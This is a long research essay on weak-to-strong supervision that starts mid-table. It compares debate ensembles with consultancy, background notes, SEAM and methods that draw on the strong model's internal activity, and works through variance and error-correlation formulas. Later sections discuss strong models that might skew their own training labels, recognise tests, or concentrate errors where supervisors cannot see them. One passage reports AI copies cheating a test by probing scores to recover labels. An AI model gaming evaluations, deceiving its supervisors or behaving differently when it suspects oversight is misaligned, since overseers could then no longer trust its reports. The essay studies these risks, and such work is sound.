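| AnthropicHH | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 50.2 |

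The debate ensemble's gains over plain training add up to 2.4 points, excluding AnthropicHH, where every score is at chance level. Giving debates to a single weak model accounts for 0.6 points. Averaging four models that read the same debates adds 0.2, and giving each of the four its own debates adds the remaining 1.6, or two thirds of the total.

Most of these steps are small enough to be due to chance on any one dataset, but the last step is the largest on every dataset. It also takes the most compute, because it needs four debates per item instead of one.

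The debates also make the four models differ, so the last step mixes the effects of debate and averaging, which Lang and colleagues' experiments can't separate. Debate itself may therefore be worth more than the 0.2 points per dataset in the split.

### Why the transcripts have to differ

A standard formula explains why averaging similar models achieves little. Suppose each model's error has variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. A correlation of 1 means that the models make identical errors, and 0 means that their errors are unrelated. *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on groups of models that debate one another, spells out the derivation. The variance of the average is the sum of all k² covariances between the errors, divided by k². Of these, k are a model's covariance with itself, which is s², and the other k(k − 1) are ρs². So

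variance of the average = [k·s² + k(k − 1)·ρs²] / k² = ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/k

The first term is the error the models share, which adding models does not change. The second is the error specific to each model, which shrinks as k grows. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026) points out that the same formula gives the risk of an investment portfolio split equally among k assets.

The table shows the variance of the average as a fraction of one model's variance.

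| Models | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.933 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.925 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.920 | 0.600 |
| 6 | 0.917 | 0.583 |
| No limit | 0.900 | 0.500 |

Averaging four models cuts the variance by 7.5% if the correlation between them is 0.9 and by 37.5% if it is 0.5. The formula matches the pattern in Lang and colleagues' results if the correlation is close to 0.9 for models that read the same debate and closer to 0.5 for models that read different debates.

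They didn't report the correlations, though, and other measurements suggest that 0.9 may be too high for models that differ only in their seed. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two Qwen judges that differed only in their seed, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Judges built on different models averaged 0.24. If the correlation were 0.37, four models would cut the variance by 47%, and a fine-tuning ensemble should have helped much more than it did.

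The mismatch probably arose because the judges in that study were poor. The trained ones averaged about 62% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%, so many of their errors were close to random and differed from one judge to the next. A Qwen-7B that is right on 90% of SciQ questions probably makes most of its mistakes on the same hard questions regardless of its random seed. Lang and colleagues could have checked this on the second half of their data.

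An earlier study, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), found a similar ranking of ensembles. It averaged the scores of several reward models, which rate text by how much people would like it, and used the average to choose the best of several summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% with five that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and 90% with five that also had different pretraining seeds.

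Pretraining a model several times is very expensive. Sampling several debates is a cheaper way to make the weak models differ. Lang and colleagues' main finding about ensembles is that sampling debates works better than changing the fine-tuning seed.

### Three, four or six models

Lang and colleagues also tested debate ensembles of three to six models on SciQ and AnthropicHH. They report a significant gap between three and four models and very similar results for four, five and six. They conclude that four is likely to work best.

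The formula predicts diminishing returns. Going from k to k + 1 models lowers the variance by (1 − ρ)s² / (k(k + 1)), so the second model removes half of the variance that averaging can remove, the third a sixth and the fourth a twelfth.

But it doesn't predict a jump followed by a plateau. The fifth and sixth models together remove another twelfth, as much as the fourth alone, so if the fourth model visibly improved the student, the next two should have improved it by about as much. The jump is more likely a chance difference between runs, especially as one of the two datasets is AnthropicHH.

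When Sang and colleagues averaged copies of GPT-2 trained on different random samples of SciQ, the labels' accuracy rose more smoothly with the number of models than in Lang and colleagues' results, and levelled off after about ten. Lang and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence for using several transcripts, but weak evidence for stopping at four.

The formula also assumes that the models are about equally good. When they aren't, averaging them can give worse results than using the best one alone. Sang and colleagues read answers from the last three layers of their small chat model. The last layer was 74.9% accurate, the two before it were 68.3% and 69.0% accurate, and a majority vote of all three was 71.7% accurate. Lang and colleagues avoid this problem because their four models have the same size and the same kind of training.

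### What averaging cannot remove

All four transcripts come from the same Qwen-14B with the same prompts. If that model has learned something false about a question, the error will probably appear in every debate, and if it hasn't learned the decisive fact, none of the debates will include it. The four weak models that read the transcripts are also copies of one model, with the same gaps in their knowledge.

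To see how this affects the labels, suppose the weak models are nearly undecided on 100 questions. Their average probability for the right verdict, taken over every debate that Qwen-14B might write about a question, is 0.55 on 70 of the questions and 0.45 on the other 30. A single debate typically moves the probability up or down from that average by 0.15.

- With one debate per question, the labels are right on about 55 of the 100.
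- With four debates, they are right on about 60.
- With an unlimited number, they are right on 70 and can't do any better.

Averaging makes the labels worse on the 30 questions where the typical debate favours the wrong answer. Labels from one debate are correct on about 11 of these questions by luck, and labels averaged over four debates are correct on about 8. Averaging makes the labels follow the typical debate more closely, so it helps only on questions where the typical debate favours the right answer.

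The example also suggests why the gains are small. If one question in ten is this close, five more correct labels per hundred close questions add only half a percentage point to overall accuracy.

Checking whether the weak models agree can't detect their shared errors either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores of a group of judges can't reveal an error that all of them share. Disagreement shows only the part of the error that averaging already reduces. If four models all give a wrong answer a probability of 0.9, their scores look the same as if the answer were right, and the student gets a confident wrong label. Finding such errors requires outside information, such as true labels for a sample of the items.

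*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how misleading agreement between models can be. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time.

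The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. This came to 2.18 for all nine models and 1.96 for the first five. At this correlation, adding more judges would not raise the effective number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

By the same formula, four weak models with a correlation of 0.39 would count as 1.8 independent ones. Lang and colleagues' four are copies of one model and read debates by one other model, so they are probably more alike than Kohli's judges and would probably count as fewer than 1.8. This is only a rough guide because the tasks are very different.

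### Better labels that barely improve the student

About a year before Lang and colleagues, Sang and colleagues combined repeated help from a strong model. Their small chat model judged each SciQ answer after reading background knowledge from Qwen-7B instead of a debate. They ran this process 11 times and combined the results, which varied somewhat because the models sample words at random.

| Labels from | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the student |
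|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| One run with background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |

The first run improved the labels by 7.3 points and the student by 2.2. The other ten runs together added another 1.9 points to the labels but only 0.3 to the student. On a test set of 2,000 questions, 0.3 points is six questions, which could easily be chance.

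Sang and colleagues suggest that the runs were too similar. That would explain why the labels stopped improving, but not why the student gained so little from the improvement that did happen.

A better explanation is that the student was already doing some of this averaging itself. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) analyses the effect mathematically under simplifying assumptions and illustrates it with the task of identifying a car's brand. Suppose the weak model uses the car's shape and the strong student uses its logo. The weak model's mistakes depend on details of the shape that have almost nothing to do with the logo, so they act like random noise in the student's training. The effect of this noise on the student is inversely proportional to the number of training examples.

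The student probably never sees the debate transcripts, so it should be unable to predict from the question when a weak model will go wrong because one debater happened to phrase something badly. Averaging over transcripts removes these errors, which are the ones the student is least likely to copy. The remaining errors are the same in every debate, so they depend on the question itself, and the student can learn them.

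On this account, a debate ensemble should improve its labels more than it improves the student. We can't check this without knowing the accuracy of Lang and colleagues' averaged labels. The student's 0.8-point gain on SciQ from using different transcripts is larger than this account would suggest. The gain may be partly luck, or 10,000 examples may be too few for the student to average out the noise on its own.

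Running four debates about each of 10,000 questions takes as much computation as running one debate about each of 40,000. If the number of examples is the problem and enough unlabelled questions exist, labelling more questions once might help the student as much as labelling fewer questions four times.

### Missing controls

Lang and colleagues compare their debate ensemble with a single model and with a fine-tuning ensemble. Three other comparisons would show how much of the gain depends on debate.

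Plain weak-to-strong training uses one weak model, so the main comparison adds both debates and averaging. The fine-tuning ensemble doesn't separate their effects, because changing only the seed does little to make models differ. A fairer control would average several weak models that read no debates, each trained on a different random sample of the labelled data.

Two other studies suggest that this control could do well. Sang and colleagues combined seven copies of GPT-2 medium in this way, which raised the labels' accuracy from 69.4% to 71.4%. Student accuracy rose from 71.7% to 72.7% when the student was GPT-2 large, and from 73.0% to 73.8% when it was GPT-2 XL.

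*EnsemW2S* combined up to five copies of Qwen2.5-3B and trained each new copy mostly on what the earlier ones got wrong. This raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-7B student by 2.0, 3.2 and 2.1 points on three question-answering datasets, compared with using a single supervisor.

These students started with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve. The ensembles in *EnsemW2S* removed about 5%, 21% and 6% of the student's mistakes, compared with 13%, 6% and 5% for Lang and colleagues' debate ensemble. Averaging without any help from the strong model can therefore produce gains of about the same size.

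If four weak models that each read a separately sampled argument for one side did as well as four that each read a different debate, the opposing debater would be adding nothing. Lang and colleagues compare debate with one-sided methods, but they don't say whether those methods also used four weak models. If they used only one, some of debate's lead comes from averaging the predictions of several models.

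In the closest test elsewhere, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant and found no reliable benefit. But the judge ruled on each consultant's program separately, so the experiment didn't average several verdicts on the same answer.

One could ask Qwen-14B, the strong model, a dozen times whether the proposed answer is correct, without assigning it a side. The share of "correct" replies roughly measures its confidence. This would take very little compute, since each reply is a single word, while four debates like the electromagnet one total about 1,000 words per item.

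Using that share as the label would remove the weak supervisor. To keep the supervisor, researchers could give the weak model the count instead of the transcript, for example "9 of 12 said correct", and train it on true labels as before. If its labels were as good as the debate ensemble's, the arguments would add nothing beyond the strong model's opinion. If they were worse, that would be the best evidence so far that the weak models learn something from the content of the debates.

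## How debate compares with other ways of improving the labels

In a debate, the weak model reads text by a model that knows more, and an opponent challenges every claim in that text. Methods that use less compute, such as giving the weak model a single argument, a short note of background facts or the strong model's own opinion, have no opponent. If one of them improves the labels as much, there is little reason to run a second debater.

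### One argument instead of two

Lang and colleagues tested two methods in which Qwen-14B writes one speech per item, with no opponent. In consultancy, they pick "correct" or "incorrect" at random and tell the model to argue for it. In market-making, which is based on a 2020 proposal by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, the weak supervisor, a Qwen-7B trained without debates, first judges the item, and Qwen-14B then argues for the verdict it rejected. For instance, if Qwen-7B accepts "electromagnets" as the answer to the scrap-iron question, Qwen-14B has to argue that the answer is wrong. In both methods, the speech replaces the debate transcript in the weak model's input.

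The table gives the student's test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | No help | Consultancy | Market-making | Debate, one weak model | Debate, four weak models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 91.5 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| BoolQ | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| CosmosQA | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| AnthropicHH | 49.5 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.2 |

Neither one-sided method did better than giving the weak model no help. The full debate method beat consultancy by 1.1 points on SciQ, 0.9 on BoolQ and 0.5 on CosmosQA. Lang and colleagues conclude that debate is better at getting truthful information from a strong model.

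The comparison favors the debate method, though. The full method averages four weak models, while the one-sided methods may have used only one. If so, it is fairer to compare them with a single weak model that read a debate. That model beats consultancy by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 points, or two questions on SciQ's test set and roughly twelve and three on the other two. The debate method also had more text to work with, because each of its transcripts contained three speeches instead of one.

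Lang and colleagues call consultancy a relatively weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A better test would have two consultants argue opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches, so that it differed from debate only in lacking rebuttals. The single-critique result of Elasky and colleagues suggests that this simpler version would do well, but no one has tested it with assigned sides and a trained reader.

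Market-making has a different weakness. Qwen-14B always argues for the verdict that the first Qwen-7B rejected, so the side it takes reveals the first Qwen-7B's verdict. Since that verdict is right on 90% of new SciQ items, a reader could label 90% of them correctly by rejecting every argument unread. This shortcut probably works even better on the training items, because the first Qwen-7B has already seen their answers. A reader trained on them could easily learn to reject whatever Qwen-14B argues, and its labels would then be close to those of a weak model without help. The student's scores fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the arguments were uninformative.

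### Background notes

A strong model can also help without arguing for an answer. In the main experiment of Sang and colleagues, Qwen-7B wrote a short note of background knowledge about each SciQ question, and the small chat model read the note before judging the proposed answer. Qwen-7B was a pretrained model that needed examples to follow, so the chat model first wrote notes of up to 30 words on random questions. Sang and colleagues thought the quality of these examples mattered little, since the examples only had to convey the task and the format.

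Qwen-7B's prompt contained the question but not the proposed answer, so the model could not argue for or against it. The notes raised the accuracy of the labels from 67.6% to 74.9% and the student's from 82.6% to 84.8%. Debates between copies of the same model had lowered both. Accuracy rose in four of the five science subjects. The gain was particularly large in chemistry, the subject of the question on which a debate misled the chat model.

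The notes probably helped because the reader no longer had to weigh two contradictory explanations, the step it failed at in debates. With a note on what organic chemistry studies, it only has to check whether "hydrogen" matches. However, nothing in the input shows when a note is wrong. Notes might also help much less with Lang and colleagues' Qwen-7B, which could already answer most of the questions correctly.

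Sang and colleagues also tested the labels by putting five labelled examples in the prompt of a student model, Qwen-7B, instead of fine-tuning it. On new items it scored 81.9% with the original labels and 82.1% with the improved ones, or 83.6% and 84.3% when each example came with a confidence score. All four scores are well above the 74.9% of the chat model with notes. The strong model was therefore a better judge than the weak model it was helping, and much of what it knew was lost when a 1.8-billion-parameter model had to judge from the notes.

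### Reasoning from a list of principles

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate kind of help, called SEAM, in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used six preference datasets, in which each item contains a request and two chatbot replies, and the label records which reply is better. The weak model was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, and the strong model was the pretrained Qwen2-7B.

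In SEAM, the strong model reasons about the replies using a list of 11 principles, such as "informative", "objective" and "law-abiding". It starts with the principle it rates as most relevant, writes out its reasoning, and then adds another principle. After each step, SEAM measures how decided the strong model has become. If the model gives one reply a probability p of being better, the score is

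score = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score is 0 when p is 0.5, about 0.28 when p is 0.8 and 0.53 when p is 0.9. If a new principle lowers the score, the model goes back and tries a different one. If that one also lowers it, the search ends. The weak model then reads the reasoning from the last step that raised the score and picks a reply. The resulting chains resemble the "fast-and-frugal trees" that psychologists use to describe quick decisions, such as where a doctor sends a patient with chest pain. Finally, SEAM discards the lowest-scoring half of the items.

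Li and colleagues designed SEAM to leave the final decision to the weak model. But SEAM's score goes up whenever the strong model becomes more confident, whether or not it is right, so the strong model's confidence determines which reasoning the weak model reads and which items the student trains on.

They compared SEAM with several other sources of labels, including debate. The table gives averages over the six datasets.

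| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| Weak model after a debate | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Weak model after consultancy | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Strong model alone | 59.0% | 58.3% |
| SEAM, all items | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| SEAM, half of the items | 66.3% | 60.1% |
| True labels | – | 67.8% |

Debate did worst. Reading a debate moved the weak model's accuracy close to chance, whether it had started above or below. On HelpSteer, a dataset about helpfulness, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 51.2%. On a harmlessness dataset where the model had mostly preferred the reply that people rejected, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.7%. Like Sang and colleagues' reader, the weak model was very small and followed a prompt, with no training on debates.

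The consultant in this study chose its own side, unlike the one in Lang and colleagues' study, so the weak model could also learn the strong model's view from its speech. A reviewer of the paper objected that this assumes the strong model is honestly trying to help. Other researchers assign the side at random because a future model might be trying to deceive its supervisor. The study therefore shows consultancy beating debate only for cooperative models.

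The same reviewer had asked whether SEAM beats a plain request to think step by step. In reply, Li and colleagues reported label accuracies of 55.9% to 57.2% for three such prompts, compared with 66.3% for SEAM. But SEAM's figure covers only the half of the items it kept. The prompts may have labelled every item, because one prompt's scores are identical to those for consultancy, which kept them all. If all three did, the comparable figure for SEAM is 60.7%, and its lead over the best prompt is 3.5 points instead of 9.1.

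Some of the results behind the averages are also odd. On one dataset, the model trained on true labels scored 50.3%, below the weak model's 54.2%, so there was no gap to recover. The gap was largest on CaiHarmless, where training on true labels gave 91.9%. SEAM's labels for that dataset were 68.2% accurate, but the student trained on them scored only 52.3%. When Li and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the strong model on three of the datasets, SEAM's student beat the student trained on the strong model's own labels by 0.4 points. With Qwen2-7B, the margin on the same datasets was about 3 points.

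### Methods that use the strong model's opinion directly

The highest PGRs so far come from methods that involve no written help. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, the copies of Claude reached 0.97, while the best of four earlier methods tuned by people reached 0.23. Those four methods were training on the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting answers from the strong model without labels, and training the strong model to write critiques for the weak one.

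Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods that the Claude copies devised. All five scored far above the human baseline on chat preferences.

| Method | PGR | What it takes from the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Find a "truth" signal inside the model, then tune for consistent answers | 0.93 | Internal activity and its own answers |
| Correct the weak labels by Bayes' rule | 0.78 | Its preference between the replies before training |
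| Keep the half of the labels that best fit the model's view of the data | 0.75 | Internal representations of the examples |
| Train on confident weak labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 | Nothing |
| Relabel the data, then soften the labels that are hard to learn | 0.62 | Its predictions and how fast it learns each example |

The best of these methods searches the strong model's internal activity for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones, without using labels. It gives more weight to examples where this direction agrees with the weak label. It then adjusts the student to give confident answers that reverse when the two replies swap places.

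The Bayes method is the clearest example of how the strong model's prediction can override a label. It estimates how reliable the weak model is on each kind of item from signs such as the weak model's confidence and whether the two models agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weak model prefers reply A and the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better, or odds of 1 to 4. If the weak model is right 60% of the time on such items, its label multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises A's chance to 27%, so the student learns to prefer B. If the weak model is right 90% of the time, its label multiplies the odds by 9, which raises A's chance to 69%, so the weak label is kept.

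Debate was not among the four earlier methods or the ten named categories into which Wen and colleagues sorted the Claude copies' ideas. The most similar method was critique training, which scored no higher than 0.23. The experiment therefore shows that other methods can close the gap on these models, but it leaves open whether debate would have failed. The models may also have been too small for debate to work. The strong one had 4 billion parameters and the weak one had half a billion, and Wen and colleagues report that ideas based on reinforcement learning or in-context learning mostly failed at this size but might work with more capable models.

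Tests on other data showed the limits of relying on the strong model's opinion. The second-best method depended heavily on what the strong model predicts without training. It scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where those predictions are much weaker. The best method still closed about half the gap on code.

The Bayes method brought no clear gain when the researchers tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 as the strong model, because the model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only for a one-word choice between two replies, without letting it reason first, and suspect that they elicited its knowledge badly. Written arguments might help most in a case like this, where a model's immediate answer reveals little of what it knows.

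The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The Claude copies could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge in effect turned the test set into a tuning set. Some copies worked out the correct labels for test items by submitting both possible answers and comparing the scores. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it caught cheating.

Some recent methods need no advice from the strong model. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from the weak model's internal activity, whether each weak label is correct, and the student trains only on the labels predicted to be correct. On knowledge questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, these students roughly matched, and sometimes beat, students trained on true labels. The chess result is notable because plain weak-to-strong training with a small supervisor closed almost none of the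 gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reverses the roles in debate. The strong model answers a question, and the weak model writes a critique that only has to point in a useful direction. A frozen copy of the strong model that can see the critique then teaches a copy that can't. The weak model never has to decide which answer is right, which small models tend to get wrong when they read debates.

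### Debate and cheaper help on the same models

These methods are hard to compare across papers because the models and data differ, but three studies tested debate and some other form of written help on the same models. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help changed the student's accuracy by, compared with training on labels from an unaided weak model. The figures for Lang and colleagues are averages over SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, with a single debate-trained weak model.

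| Study | Weak model | Debate | Other written help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sang and colleagues | 1.8 billion parameters, prompted | −0.4 | Background notes: +2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters, prompted | −3.2 | Consultancy: +1.7; SEAM on all items: +3.4 |
| Lang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, trained | +0.2 | Consultancy: 0.0; market-making: −0.1 |

With a small prompted reader, debate did worse than every alternative in the table. With a larger reader trained on true labels, it did better by a few tenths of a point, but only against speakers who could not choose their side. Nobody has given a trained reader neutral notes or the reasoning of a strong model that picks its own side, the kinds of help that worked best elsewhere.

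Notes would be the more useful test because they are much shorter, with four 30-word notes coming to 120 words per item and four debates to about 1,000. Researchers could train four copies of Qwen-7B on true labels, each with its own set of notes by Qwen-14B, and average their labels as in the debate ensemble. If a student trained on those averaged labels reached 92.6% on SciQ, that would show that the gain did not depend on the two sides opposing each other. If it stayed near 91.5%, the case for using a second debater would be much stronger than it is now.

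## What happens when the labels depend on the model being supervised

In plain weak-to-strong training, the strong model does not influence the labels it is trained on, so a label can contradict something false the model has learned.

Debate weakens that check. Qwen-14B writes the arguments, Qwen-7B shifts its labels towards the arguments it finds convincing, and Qwen-14B then trains on those labels. Qwen-14B's false beliefs can therefore end up in its own training labels. Training Qwen-7B on true labels limits this but can't rule it out. Lang and colleagues don't report how accurate the labels are on questions that Qwen-14B gets wrong, so we don't know how many of its mistakes end up in the labels.

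### Honest mistakes that both copies share

The two debaters are copies of one model, so they have the same false beliefs. In the format of Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the proposer. A critic that shares the proposer's mistake will usually do so, and the judge then reads two endorsements of a wrong answer. Lang and colleagues always assign one copy to the true side, which is better, but when the model is mistaken, that copy has to defend a verdict the model believes is false, using only what the model knows. If the debaters in the "hydrogen" example had never learned that organic chemistry studies carbon compounds, the copy arguing against "hydrogen" would have had no decisive point to make.

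A better average can hide this. Suppose the strong model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. The weak model alone is right on 80% of the questions, both where the strong model is right and where it is wrong. After reading debates, the weak model is right on 95% of the questions the strong model gets right, but on only 35% of those the strong model gets wrong.

| Correct labels from | Strong model right (900) | Strong model wrong (100) | All 1,000 |
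|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Weak model with debate | 855 | 35 | 890 |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 89%. On the 100 questions where the student needed correcting, it falls from 80% to 35%.

The remaining errors are also worse. Debate reduces the number of wrong labels from 200 to 110, but the number that fall on questions the strong model gets wrong rises from 20 to 65. Those 65 labels match the student's existing answers, so it will learn them easily and probably become more confident in them. Averaging several weak models can't remove these errors, because the same mistakes influence every debate.

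However, debate also makes the labels more accurate when they contradict the strong model. Without debate, the labels contradict it on 260 questions and are right on 80 of them (31%). With debate, they contradict it on 80 questions and are right on 35 (44%). Debate therefore gives the student fewer corrections, but it also reduces the number of wrong contradictions from 180 to 45. A student that could tell corrections from mistakes would do better with the labels made without debate, while one that couldn't might do better with the labels made with debate.

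### What happens when models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of how alike two models' mistakes are. For yes-or-no answers, it reduces to

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the agreement two models with the same accuracies would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two such models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and, on multiple-choice questions, counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

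In the invented example, I made the two models' mistakes unrelated, so the weak model's own labels have a similarity of 0 to the strong model's answers. With debate, observed agreement is 92% and expected agreement is 81.2%, so the similarity rises to 0.57.

Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity between student and supervisor affects weak-to-strong training. They trained students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues. Students gained less on tasks where they already resembled their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. It shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, but remained statistically significant.

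This finding concerns similarity that the two models already have from pretraining. Debate would create similarity by having one model read the other's arguments, and it would also make the labels more accurate. Goel and colleagues did not test that case, and they note that their evidence is correlational.

They also found that models used as judges rate other models more highly when those models make mistakes like their own. Nine judge models marked free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. The bias remained after controlling for accuracy, and it was stronger in the smaller judges. Qwen-7B is a small judge from the same family as Qwen-14B, so it may be more likely than another judge to accept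 Qwen-14B's mistakes. Training on true labels should reduce this bias, but nobody has measured by how much.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

### Whether the student needed those corrections

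A good reply to the invented example is that weak-to-strong training is meant to bring out what the strong model already knows. If the strong model is wrong on those 100 questions because it lacks the knowledge, it would probably get many of them wrong even after training on true labels. The labels matter most on the other 900 questions, where debate cuts the number of wrong labels from 180 to 45.

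Goel and colleagues found evidence for and against this reply. They divided the test questions by whether the weak supervisor was right and whether a strong model trained on true labels was right. Where only the true-label model was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. It can't have learned those answers from its supervisor, so it must have known them already. But where only the weak supervisor was right, the student was still right 42.2% of the time. They conclude that supervisors also pass on knowledge that the strong model lacks.

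That 42.2% probably overestimates what students learn from their supervisors. The true-label model gets all of those questions wrong by definition, but some of them will be borderline cases that a second model trained on the same true labels would get right.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
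| Strong model trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Right wherever the supervisor or the true-label model is right | 89.2% |

The last row shows how well a student could perform if it learned everything its supervisor could teach it. This is 2.9 points above the usual ceiling, so independent supervision offers a modest gain that elicitation alone can't.

How the researcher decides that the strong model is "wrong" also matters. The debaters are pretrained models with no training on the task. A pretrained model continues text the way people write, so it may repeat a popular misconception in a debate even though training on true labels would bring out the right answer. In that case, the student had the knowledge, but the supervisor learned the misconception from the debate.

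The reply is weakest when supervision is meant to change the model's behaviour. If a model tends to flatter people or hide its errors, its supervisors want to correct that tendency, and eliciting what the model already does would preserve it. So whether the 100 questions matter depends on what they are about, which the overall accuracy doesn't show.

### A model with a stake in the labels

Lang and colleagues call the strong model "untrustworthy" and warn that it may mislead people intentionally. But they did not test a model that does so, since Qwen-14B defends false answers only when prompted to.

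Suppose instead that training gave a future model a goal that wrong labels would advance. Both copies would share that goal. The original proposal for debate relies on each side gaining something by exposing the other, but Lang and colleagues' debaters earn no reward for winning. If both copies favoured the same label, only the prompt would make them argue against each other.

The true labels offer some protection, because Qwen-7B can learn from them to discount misleading arguments. This works only if the debaters behave the same way on labelled and unlabelled questions, but a capable model might be able to tell them apart.

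In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike described training on tasks that nobody can check as a "leap of faith on generalization". He expected superhuman models to understand when their developers were taking that leap, which makes the leap a natural moment for a model to turn against them.

This would be hard to notice. In another invented example, the labels are right on 89% of 1,000 questions, as before, except that 20 of the questions touch on something the model has a stake in, and the labels are right on only 2 of those. Overall accuracy falls from 89% to about 87.4%. That 1.6-point drop is about the size of the gains from debate in the published experiments, and about as hard to tell apart from chance.

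Recent tests suggest that models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests, adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

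A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its own behavioural audits and looked for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company reported such cases in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but said little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that behaved better when it suspected a test would mislead its evaluators, while one that only worded its answers more cautiously might not.

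None of these tests involved debates or labels, but they suggest that a strong model may be able to tell questions with known answers from questions without them.

### Where a student goes wrong when its goals conflict

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, tested whether a student misbehaves mainly where its supervisor can't detect it. They trained small models to prefer harmless replies to harmful ones, then used them to label data for larger student models. Some students also had a second, conflicting objective. One version of the training directly rewarded harmful predictions, and a more realistic version taught the student to prefer helpful replies as well as harmless ones.

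The researchers counted the questions that a student got right without the second objective and wrong with it. The "deception score" was the share of these in the worst area, where the strong model knew the answer and the weak model did not. A model counted as knowing an answer if, after training on true labels, it gave the right reply a probability of at least 75%. If a student lost 50 correct answers because of the second objective and 20 of them were in that area, the score was 0.4.

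Most scores in the first set of experiments were about 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. The scores rose as the gap between the two models widened, and faster than the size of the worst area did, so Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

"Deception" is too strong a word for what they measured. The score shows only where the errors fall, and a simpler process could produce the same pattern. When the weak model doesn't know an answer, its label is often close to 50% or wrong, so it does little to counter the second objective. The student would then follow the second objective there first, without having any representation of what its supervisor knows. The effect also appeared when the students saw only which reply the weak model preferred and not its probability. This rules out the simplest form of the explanation,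 but labels are still wrong more often where the supervisor is ignorant. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their test without a second objective.

The result is worrying on either reading because the errors are concentrated where the supervisor can't find them. Training only on weak labels that were both correct and confident did not help. Adding a model of intermediate size, which learned from the weak model and then supervised the strong one, lowered the scores somewhat. The researchers suggest this is because the intermediate model knows some answers that the weak model doesn't.

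Debate might help for the same reason, since good arguments give a weak model more information about the question. But in Lang and colleagues' method, that information comes from the student itself, whereas an intermediate model is a separate source.

### Two methods with a shared weakness

Debate and weak-to-strong training can protect against each other's failures if they tend to fail in different circumstances, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is still 10%, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

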